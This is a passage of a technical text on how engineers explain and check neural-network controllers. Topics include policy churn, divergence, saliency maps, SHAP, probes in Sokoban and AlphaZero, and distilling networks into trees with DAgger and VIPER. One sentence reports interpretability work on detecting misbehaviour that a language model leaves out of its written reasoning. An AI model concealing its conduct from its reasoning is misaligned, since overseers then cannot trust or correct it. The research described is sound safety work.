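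Value networks can also err in a consistent direction. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studied real robots whose human supervisors sometimes took over, and found that an existing method's Q-network overrated the poor actions it was checked on in all five tasks. This was apparently because credit for the eventual success spread back to the robot's actions before the human stepped in. In language-model training, *Start Classifying* (2026) found that value networks trained in the usual way overrated likely failures and underrated likely successes. Training the network to sort values into ranges removed most of this bias. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found a similar flattening of values outside language, in a small artificial problem where it worsened as the number of states grew.

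A value estimate is safer to use with a measure of its uncertainty. *Optimal Control with Learned Critics under Unmodeled State Dependencies* (2026) trains a network with several value outputs and multiplies the network's influence on the controller by e^(−κσ), where σ measures how much the outputs disagree and κ sets how strongly disagreement reduces that influence. With κ = 1, a disagreement of 2 reduces the influence to about 14%. An operator could also treat high disagreement as a warning, although the outputs can agree on a wrong value.

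### Policy churn

Updating a table changes only the entries being updated. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how far the effects of an update spread in a network. They trained Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 15 Atari games and compared the network before and after a single update based on 32 stored steps of play. The action with the highest Q-value changed in about 9% of situations sampled from the agent's past experience. A larger agent with a different design changed its preferred action in about 6%.

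Late in training, when the scores had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Over ten million updates, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure was about one.

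The researchers tested several possible causes of churn. It continued when they fixed the distribution of the training data and when the network learned from actual returns instead of its own estimates. It fell sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. They concluded that churn probably comes from noisy updates to a network in which every update can affect every state. Many of the changes in preferred action are harmless because several actions often lead to the same result. Some are useful because they make the agent explore without added randomness.

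Because of churn, an explanation of a controller's decision may be out of date after the next update. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the network before they examine it, but not if the controller keeps learning in the plant. The point at which they stop training also matters, because one more update may produce a policy with the same score that acts differently in some states.

In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) extended the finding to PPO and other actor-critic methods. Churn in the values alters the policy's next update, and churn in the policy alters the values. They reduced churn and improved learning by penalizing changes to the network's outputs on a separate batch of examples. In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that churn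 grows as networks trained on a series of tasks lose their ability to learn, which is a concern for any controller meant to adapt over years.

Separate training runs can also produce different policies with similar scores. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) reduces this variation by making the policy more random wherever its Q-values are uncertain. The policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where α is a temperature. Suppose one run's Q-values are −0.47 for pushing left and −0.40 for pushing right, and another run's are reversed. With α = 0.01, the first run's policy pushes right 99.9% of the time and the second's 0.1%. With α = 0.1, they push right 67% and 33% of the time.

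The method trains two Q-networks within each run and raises α where they disagree, on the assumption that networks from separate runs would disagree in much the same places. Across 18 simulated control tasks, it cut the divergence between runs about a hundredfold without reducing performance, though training needed somewhat more data. If an engineer retrains a controller this way, an earlier analysis is more likely to still apply.

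### Why learning can diverge

Value estimates can also grow without limit when a method combines function approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy learning, a combination Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad". Bootstrapping means updating an estimate towards a target that contains other estimates, as Q-learning does. Off-policy learning means training on data from a different policy than the one being evaluated, for example on old logs.

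A small example adapted from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows how it works. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. Suppose the approximation has a single parameter θ, with V(1) = θ and V(2) = 2θ. Setting θ = 0 would make both values correct. With γ = 0.99, an update from state 1 gives:

target = 0 + 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ

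new θ = θ + α(1.98θ − θ) = θ(1 + 0.98α)

Raising V(1) towards its target also raises V(2), which raises the target again. With a step size α of 0.1 and θ starting at 1, θ reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates.

Removing any one of the three features stops θ from growing in this example. In a table, V(1) could change without affecting V(2). Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, which is 0. If the data came from running the system, nearly all updates would be from state 2, where the target is slightly below the current estimate, so θ would shrink. θ grows only if more than about 4% of the updates come from state 1.

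*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the divergence of a six-state example that Baird published in 1995 to its combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and learning from data that the current policy did not generate. The survey says TD-Gammon succeeded because, although it used bootstrapping and a neural network, it learned from its own current play. The survey also holds that any two of the three features are safe together, which is too strong for neural networks. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a case in which learning diverged even with data from the current policy.

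DQN combines all three features, because it learns from a store of old experience. It calculates its targets with an older copy of the network, which Double DQN refreshes every 120,000 frames of play. In the two-state example, the older copy would slow the growth of θ without stopping it. If all the updates came from state 1, θ would approach 1.98 times its old value before each refresh. Another remedy is to add up the rewards over several steps before using an estimate. *Analysis of Off-Policy n-Step TD-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that this works for linear approximations if the number of steps is large enough. The example needs 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ × 2 is just below 1.

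Severe divergence is easy to detect. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so an estimate of 11,500 must be wrong. This check misses smaller errors, such as an estimate of 60 where the true value is 40.

### What remains readable

The written reward and the simulator are the same whether the policy is a table or a network. Shioda and colleagues found the faulty ranking by comparing the Q-network with simulated returns, without inspecting any weights. Where outcomes are random, engineers can average many runs from the same state. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) uses 256 runs per state to check a language model's value estimates, which reduces the random error to a sixteenth of a single run's.

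An engineer can also compute the network's action in any state, including states too dangerous to try on the real machine. Anderson did this by plotting the policy's output against the pole's angle and angular velocity, with the cart's position and velocity fixed at three settings. The plots showed the strategy far more clearly than the network's 35 weights did. A diagonal boundary separated left pushes from right pushes. When the cart was near the right-hand end of the track, the boundary shifted so that the controller kept the pole leaning slightly left, which brought the cart back towards the middle.

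This works best with few measurements. With 20, there are far too many combinations of values to check, so engineers have to choose which states to examine and may miss important ones.

When a neural network policy takes sensor readings as inputs, each reading still measures a known quantity. The ventilation controller receives zone temperatures, carbon dioxide levels, outdoor conditions and its own previous commands. An engineer can raise the carbon dioxide reading for one zone and see whether the controller brings in more outdoor air. But the controller doesn't receive duct pressures or wall temperatures, so the same readings can come from buildings in different physical conditions, which may need different commands.

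## Explaining a trained network from its inputs and its internal activity

An engineer who wants to know why a network chose an action can examine its inputs or its activations, which are the numbers that the hidden units compute from those inputs. Attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to the action. Engineers can also use probes to look for familiar concepts in the activations, or use interventions, which change the activations, to see whether the action changes. These explanations are all post-hoc, so engineers have to check their fidelity, and several published ones that looked sensible failed when researchers tested them.

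### Saliency maps and Shapley values

If the input is an image, the usual form of attribution is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affected the output. Researchers make a perturbation saliency map in four steps:

1. They run the network on the image and record its outputs, such as a score for each action.
2. They blur a small patch, which removes the detail there, and run the network again.
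3. They measure how far the outputs moved. One common measure is half the sum of the squared changes. If the scores for left and right go from 2.0 and 0.5 to 1.4 and 0.7, the result is ½ × (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.20.
4. They repeat this for patches all over the image and colour each patch by its result.

Some versions cover whole objects with the background colour instead of blurring patches. In an actor-critic system, the policy and the value function can have separate maps.

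Engineers often use Shapley values to explain a controller that has a few named sensors, and usually calculate them with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among members whose contributions depend on who else takes part.

Suppose that a controller sets the power of an air compressor from two readings, the current pressure and the forecast demand. The pressure is low, the forecast is high, and the controller commands 90% power. The engineer picks a reference state, here normal pressure and average demand, and runs the policy on all four combinations:

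| Pressure | Forecast demand | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Average | 40% |
| Low | Average | 60% |
| Normal | High | 50% |
| Low | High | 90% |

Low pressure adds 20 points if the forecast is still average, but 40 points if the forecast is already high. The Shapley value averages the two:

pressure: ½ × (60 − 40) + ½ × (90 − 50) = 30 points

forecast: ½ × (50 − 40) + ½ × (90 − 60) = 20 points

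Together they account for the full 50 points between the reference command and the actual one. With n inputs, the value for input j is:

φ_j = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs other than j that already have their current values, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f is the command when the remaining inputs have their reference values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S change before j.

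The result depends on the reference, even for the same controller at the same moment. If the engineer had chosen low pressure and average demand as the reference, the reference command would be 60%, and the forecast would get all 30 points of the difference while the pressure would get none. Readers can't tell what a Shapley chart explains unless they know the reference.

Replacing inputs separately can also create states that never occur, such as two thermometers in the same room disagreeing by ten degrees. The network wasn't trained on such states, but its output there still counts towards the explanation. The number of combinations doubles with every added input, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

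Calculating the gradient, which is how much the command changes when one input changes very slightly, takes less computation. Gradients and Shapley values can differ without either being wrong. If low pressure has pushed a compressor to full power, a slightly lower pressure changes nothing, so the gradient is zero. The Shapley value is still large because the compressor would not be at full power if the pressure were normal.

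### A controller for compressed air

Factories use compressed air to drive machinery, and storing it at a higher pressure than necessary wastes electricity. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to run a tool manufacturer's three 30-kilowatt compressors. Two can vary their speed, and the third is either on or off. The reward penalizes electricity costs, excess pressure and switching the on-off compressor too often.

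The researchers trained the policy in a simulator based on about two weeks of factory measurements, then tested it in simulation against the recorded demand. On one representative day, the policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller because it kept the pressure lower. The pressure also stayed below the 8 bar limit. They left tests over more days to later work.

They held the pressure at fixed values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, gradually raised the forecast demand and plotted the policy's commands. At the lower pressures, output rose with demand, with jumps where the policy brought in another compressor. They then averaged the gradients over 800 random states and calculated SHAP values for 120 states, using 1,024 random states as the reference instead of a single one. Seven inputs give 128 combinations, so an exact calculation would take about 131,000 runs of the network for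 each state explained.

Gradients and SHAP both ranked pressure as the most important input. The forecast for the next five seconds usually came second, and the compressors' current loads mattered little. Low pressure and high forecasts raised the commands, as an engineer would expect. The two rankings differed in one of the four set-ups, where SHAP placed one compressor's load above the first forecast.

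This is reasonable evidence that the policy responds to pressure and demand in the right direction. It shows much less about how the policy divides the work among the compressors, because Bezold and colleagues explained the sum of the commands. If an input raises one compressor's command by 30 points and lowers another's by 30, the input's SHAP value is zero. To learn why the on-off compressor started, an operator would need a separate calculation for that compressor. The network also has a memory component, so its commands can depend on earlier readings, but the analyzed states contained only the current pressure, the forecasts and the compressor loads.

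Vouros (2023) argues in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that detailed numerical assessments help people who study a model's inner workings, but don't give operators the qualitative understanding they need to predict what the system will do in other circumstances.

Bezold and colleagues also calculated SHAP values for a policy trained for only five rounds. The load of one compressor ranked above pressure and the forecasts. They concluded that SHAP charts are informative only once a policy is competent. But the chart may have accurately described a bad policy, in which case it was useful because it revealed the problem.

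Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution, probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

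### A drone that collects cubes

A camera image has no named inputs to rank in a chart. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Trustworthy Autonomy*, tried several ways of explaining vision-based policies for a simulated drone, with the safety of cyber-physical systems in mind. The drone could move left, right or forward, and earned a reward of 1 for hitting each of three cubes. The researchers compared a good policy, a poor one that collected cubes only by chance, and one that collected every cube on the right and none on the left.

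The researchers first arranged hundreds of camera images on a plane so that similar images lay close together, and coloured each image by the action it triggered. For the good policy, most colours formed sensible groups. But two groups of very similar images, both with a cube at the left edge, triggered opposite actions. The raw data showed that the drone got stuck in these situations, moving back and forth between left and right. The average score had not revealed this fault, and the researchers found it without examining the network's internal calculations.

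Luo and colleagues also started from random images and adjusted the pixels to maximize the probability of one action. For the good policy, the image for "left" had a dark area on the left, where a cube would block the view. For the policy that never went left, only an empty view produced a strong preference for moving left. They traced this policy's fault to a learning rate that was too high. The drone had succeeded early by going right and forward, and the large updates practically eliminated the left action. They lowered the rate and retrained the policy.

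The third method, Grad-CAM, highlights the regions of a real image that raised the probability of the chosen action. An image network computes many channels, which are grids of activations that each respond to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM gives each channel a weight equal to the average effect of its activations on the action's probability, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

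map = the larger of 0 and (α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … )

where A₁ is the first channel and α₁ is its weight. With the good policy, the cubes were bright, along with some of the ground. With the policy that never went left, the cubes were dark and the horizon was bright, so the researchers concluded that the shape of the horizon triggered its actions and the cubes did not.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the policy's record of collecting every cube on the right. A cube in front of the horizon changes the horizon's visible shape, so the policy may have been responding to cubes indirectly. Removing the cube from the simulator while leaving the horizon unchanged would have helped settle the question.

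### Changing the game to test the map

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, ran tests of this kind on Atari games. They first reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning, and found 46 claims in 11 papers, all about Atari games. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the network had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that a network had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

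Atrey and colleagues argue that blurring pixels is a poor test of such claims because it produces images that the game could never show. They used a version of the games in which they could change the game's state, such as the position of a brick or an enemy, and have the game draw the new image. They then checked whether the saliency map changed as it should if the explanation were correct.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Networks that play it famously dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The saliency map is bright at the tunnel, which suggests that the network has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Shifting the bricks to the left made the tunnel less salient, and shifting them to the right made it more salient. Mirroring the bricks, paddle and ball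 together did not preserve the pattern either. The network may still respond to a tunnel in the usual place, but it has not learned a general rule about tunnels.

The second experiment used Amidar, in which a player covers a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers changed only the displayed number, by fixing it, counting it down, resetting it at intervals or replacing it with random values. The network's play got worse to varying degrees, so the map had correctly identified the score as something the network depended on, though no human player would use it to navigate. But the maps stayed almost the same whether play got slightly or much worse. The correlation between changes in saliency and changes in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so an engineer could not have used the maps to predict how badly a faulty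 display would affect play.

The third experiment tested an impression from watching the saliency maps, that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found almost no relationship between distance and saliency, which was enough to reject this explanation before they intervened. Moving the enemies closer or further away also had almost no effect on saliency.

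Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unreliable as explanations. Engineers could test such hypotheses about a plant's controller in a simulator. If a saliency map or SHAP chart suggests that the controller responds to rising demand, they can raise the simulated demand and let the pressures and flows change with it, instead of editing one reading.

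### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A policy can depend on the wrong object even when its importance map also highlights the right one. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball past a computer-controlled opponent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on the game's images scored well, and that their importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. Someone looking at these maps would probably conclude that the networks were following the ball.

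The researchers discovered otherwise with a policy that they had built from named concepts. It works in three stages:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the ball and the player's paddle.
3. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and the researchers then copy it into a decision tree.

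The tree for Pong based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This was because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. In 10,000 sampled frames, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

This led Delfosse and colleagues to test the ordinary networks as well, by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. The scores of both the concept-based policy and the ordinary networks fell to about the level of random play, although the ball was still visible. Hiding the opponent also makes the image unfamiliar, which could itself lower a network's score. The researchers therefore also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball, so that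 its position no longer reveals where the ball is. They concluded that the importance maps were misleading about what the networks used.

The concept-based policy was easy to correct. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new policy, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible. An ordinary image network has no particular input or unit that stands for the opponent, so an engineer can't remove it this way and would have to change the training instead, for example by hiding the opponent in some games.

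Across nine Atari games, the policies based on named concepts scored about as well as ordinary networks or better. The comparison favors the concept-based policies, because the ordinary networks ran without some of their usual preprocessing. In Kangaroo, the ordinary networks averaged 790 points, compared with about 13,300 in an older version of the game with the standard settings. The concept-based policies also received nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory. With a simulated detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, a neural network using the same concepts did noticeably worse in only one game. A larger limitation is that people have to supply the concepts. The list used here could not represent a maze, which matters in Ms. Pac-Man.

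Many industrial controllers receive named measurements, so they need no object detector. They can still learn shortcuts like the one in Pong, because measurements in a plant often rise and fall together. Two temperature sensors on the same pipe may agree for years while the controller relies on only one. An engineer can find out which one by changing each reading separately in the simulator, before that sensor breaks.

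### Probes and interventions

Attribution treats the network as a box with inputs and outputs. A probe goes inside. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from the network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe gives each possible answer k its own weights, w_k, and calculates a weighted sum of the activations g:

score for k = w_k · g

Suppose a network for the cart and pole has two hidden units with activations of 0.8 and −0.2, and the probe predicts which way the pole leans. If the weights for "left" are 2 and 1, the score is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. If the weights for "right" are −1 and 0.5, the score is −0.8 − 0.1 = −0.9. The score for "left" is higher, so the probe predicts that the pole leans left.

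If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the lean, but the network may not use it. Anderson's pole balancer had a hidden unit that responded clearly to the pole's motion but had no significant effect on the pushes. A powerful probe may also compute the concept from other information in the activations, so researchers usually keep probes simple and compare them with probes that receive only the network's raw input.

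To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and let the network continue from there. In the example, they could add twice the "right" weights to the activations, which become −1.2 and 0.8. The score for "left" falls to −1.6 and the score for "right" rises to 1.6. If the network now pushes right instead of left, the change in activations must have caused it, because the actual pole hasn't moved and nothing else has changed.

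Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough change to the activations may disrupt the network in a way that has nothing to do with the concept. Researchers can check for this by making a random change of the same size. If the random change has the same effect, the effect is not specific to the probe's weights.

### Planning in Sokoban

The most detailed use of these methods on reinforcement learning concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Programs such as DeepMind's MuZero handle such problems by using a model of the game to search through possible futures. In 2019, DeepMind researchers trained a network that had no such model or search procedure, but it played as if it were planning. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

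This behaviour could have come from a large collection of rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design to find out whether it did. They define planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and being influenced by them when acting.

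The puzzles have an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The network has three layers with memory and updates each of them three times before every move. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the grid, which makes it possible to look for concepts square by square. Bush and colleagues chose two:

- the direction from which the player will next step onto this square, or "never"
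- the direction in which the player will next push a box off this square, or "never"

Both concepts describe the future, so the researchers could label a square only after the network had finished the puzzle. They trained linear probes on 3,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Each probe read the 32 activations for one square and chose among five answers, so it had only 160 weights. The probes did far better than similar probes that read only the current board. Adding the activations for the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores information about a square mostly in that square's activations.

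When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow was missing. The researchers could watch these paths develop from one internal update to the next. In one example, the network began with a short route for a box, which turned out to be blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. Several paths often grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The researchers liken this to bidirectional search, which looks for a route from both ends.

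These pictures suggest that the network plans, but they don't show that the plans affect its moves. A network that chose its moves by simple rules might still contain information about where it was likely to go. Bush and colleagues therefore used the probes to change the network's internal plan, and found that they could steer it into forming and carrying out a different one. They also found that the network began to form plans at the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computing time.

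Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues separately studied a network of this kind and also used probes to change its later actions. They found that the network sometimes paced back and forth before a difficult part of a puzzle, which gave it more time to compute before attempting that part, though someone watching only its moves would probably have called the pacing a fault.

In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues traced part of the mechanism to the weights. Particular channels hold the planned moves in particular directions, and the connections between them extend a path one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can develop. This comes closer to explaining how the network works than any saliency map does, but it covers only part of one network for one puzzle.

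### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network with an explicit search, so researchers already knew that it plans, but they didn't know what the network had learned about positions. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained probes for a broad range of human chess concepts, such as threats and king safety, at different layers and stages of training. They found that many of these concepts could be predicted from the network's activations. This is evidence that the network contained information about those concepts, but it doesn't show how the network used that information.

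Searching for human concepts can only find ones that humans have already thought of. Lisa Schut and colleagues therefore looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated its preferred lines of play from inferior ones. They discarded directions that also described human games well and kept those that helped another network play better on related positions. The remaining concepts had no names, so the researchers represented each one by a set of chess positions.

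Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each tried some of the positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved, but with so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The grandmasters also had years of expertise that helped them generalize from examples without a verbal explanation, so the result does not show that an ordinary operator could learn from a plant controller in the same way.

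### From board games to machinery

The strongest evidence about what happens inside these networks comes from games. In Sokoban and chess, the rules are exact and the whole board is visible, and Sokoban's squares correspond neatly to groups of activations. A compressor room has no comparable grid, and its measurements are noisy and continuous. The compressed-air study tested the network's inputs and outputs but did not probe its activations.

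Probes could nevertheless be useful for machinery. The ventilation controller that Shioda and colleagues studied does not receive wall temperatures, which affect how quickly a room warms up. A version with memory might estimate them from earlier readings. A simulator that calculates wall temperatures could supply the labels for a probe, and an intervention could then test whether the controller's estimate affects the dampers. However, the probe will learn any errors in the simulated temperatures.

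Explaining a network completely is a much more ambitious goal, and some of the largest efforts have moved away from it. In December 2025, Smith and several colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to break language models down into understandable components and describe how these interact, but a complete account has proven difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

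Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate activations into text, which it presents as a response to earlier tools whose output was hard to interpret. This approach suits a model that already works with language. A compressor controller has not learned language, so researchers would need another way to connect its activations to descriptions an operator could read.

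Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is less pessimistic about complete accounts and argues that researchers gave up too early on studying individual units. Many units in an influential image network seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the field concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata mostly blames that network's design and weak tools. Almost none of the units in the network's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

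Controllers for machinery are also far smaller than language models. The neural network for the compressed-air system has two layers of 128 units and a memory component, so one person could examine every unit. But even a full explanation of its policy would not show whether the pressure stays below 8 bar, because, as with a linear controller, that also depends on the compressors, the tank and the demand for air.

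## Replacing the network with a tree, an equation or a program

Engineers can use a trained network to produce a controller that people can read, such as a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, argues that they should first decide whether the tree should replace the network or explain it. A replacement has to earn a high reward, but it doesn't have to choose the same actions as the network. If the network will keep running the plant and the tree only explains it, the tree has to match the network's actions, including the bad ones, because a tree that performed better would hide the network's faults.

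Bewley takes the argument from a 2004 critique by Zhou, which concerned classifiers. When a network mislabels an example, a copy can't both agree with the network and give the right answer. The conflict is worse in control, because there is no list of right actions and two controllers can earn the same total reward while acting quite differently. Fidelity also depends on whether researchers compare the two controllers in the states that the network visits, the states that the tree visits, or a few states chosen for their importance.

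A copy with very high fidelity can still control badly. Bewley describes decision trees that copied car-driving policies. The largest trees agreed with the original policies in more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In another study that Bewley cites, a tree copied a network that played a Mario game. The tree's reward levelled off about 30% below the network's, and doubling the tree's size did not help.

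### Why copying recorded actions fails

Training a simpler policy to imitate a more complex one is called distillation. The obvious method is to record the states that the network visits and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to the recording by supervised learning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this works poorly in a closed loop. The recording contains only states that a competent controller reaches, so the tree's first mistake can take the system into a state outside the recording, where the tree is more likely to make another.

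Suppose the tree makes a mistake once in every 1,000 steps, and a run lasts 1,000 steps. If the tree recovers from each mistake immediately, it will make about one per run. If it never recovers from the first, it will act wrongly for an average of 368 steps. For an error rate ε on the recorded states and a run of T steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε, so doubling the length of a run may quadruple the number of mistakes.

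Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. For a network and a tree, it works as follows:

1. The network controls the system, and researchers fit a first tree to its states and actions.
2. The tree controls the system, and researchers record the states it reaches.
3. The network supplies the action that it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Researchers add these examples to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree.
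5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that performs best in a separate test.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the third step as asking the expert whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. The expert can be a person, but a network can label millions of states with little compute.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a floating track. A linear controller learned to imitate a person's steering from the screen image. When it learned only from recordings of the person's driving, more data did not reduce its falls, because most laps were alike and contained few examples of recovery. With DAgger, it stopped falling after 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a controller trained only on the expert's recordings often got stuck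 against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further back. DAgger's early controllers also got stuck, but the training data then included what the expert would do to escape.

### How VIPER weights the mistakes

A small tree can't match a large network everywhere, and some of its mistakes lose more reward than others. DAgger counts them all equally. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the example of a corridor to show why this is a problem. The controller starts in the middle. A side exit near the left end gives a large reward, and the right end gives a slightly smaller one, so the best policy goes left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy at every step but one, yet it misses the exit and earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees at almost every step and earns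 nearly the maximum.

Their method, VIPER, extends DAgger by giving each recorded state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q-value in s

Both values describe the network's policy, so the weight is the largest loss in expected reward that a single wrong action could cause if the network took over again afterwards. VIPER samples states in proportion to their weights to make a new training set, then fits the tree to it.

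The example below uses invented values for the cart and pole, with Anderson's reward of −1 for a failure. The recording contains 1,000 states of three kinds.

| State | Q, push right | Q, push left | Weight | Number recorded | Share before weighting | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole upright and almost still | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.01 | 900 | 90% | 34.5% |
| Pole leaning slightly right | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.09 | 90 | 9% | 31% |
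| Pole about to fall to the right | −0.10 | −1.00 | 0.90 | 10 | 1% | 34.5% |

Multiplying each number by its weight gives 9, 8.1 and 9, which determine the new shares. A tree that always pushed the wrong way in the third state would still be 99% accurate on the original recording, but it would be wrong more than a third of the time on the weighted data. The algorithm that fits the tree therefore strongly favors trees that get this state right.

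With three or more actions, the formula can overstate the harm of a mistake, because it uses the worst action even if the tree is likely to choose one that is only slightly inferior. The weights also depend on the network's Q-values, which can rank actions wrongly, as they did in the ventilation controller. But VIPER needs only a rough estimate of which states are dangerous, not an exact ranking of actions.

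Bastani and colleagues compared the trees with the networks they came from:

| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, moving to the right | 200 (maximum) | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong, against a wall | 250 (maximum) | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 (maximum) | 21 | 769 |
| Simulated running "cheetah" | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

The nodes include the tests and the final actions, which are the leaves. The cart-pole tree therefore has one test and two actions, and anyone can understand it at a glance. The Atari tree received seven measurements, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score. For a score of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes, while VIPER needed 127. The cheetah's tree has 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to take in.

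Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because it is easier to prove things about trees than about networks. Bewley criticizes their paper for mixing the two aims, because it fits the tree to states the tree itself visits and then uses the tree to prove properties of the network. The second part of this criticism seems unfair, since Bastani and colleagues claim the properties for the tree and report a fault in one tree that its network did not share. But that fault supports Bewley's larger point, because anyone who had used that tree to explain the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

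### How much performance small trees lose

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. On eight tasks, the trees nearly matched or exceeded the networks' scores. On the other two, which involved walking and running, the simulated cheetah's tree scored 5,023 against its network's 8,898, and the two-legged walker's tree scored 1,815 against 3,917. Rajeswaran and colleagues' linear policies had come much closer to the networks of 2017 on the same two bodies, so the trees' lower scores don't show that these tasks require a network.

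Ringer and Tokic then made the trees smaller. Their most successful method counts how often the controller uses each node, removes the least-used ones and runs the controller again. If the reward has fallen too far, it restores the nodes responsible, because a node can be essential even if the controller rarely uses it. A cart-pole tree went from eight leaves to six without losing reward. On a lunar landing task, the score was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32. The scores varied so much between runs that the order of these figures may be partly due to chance.

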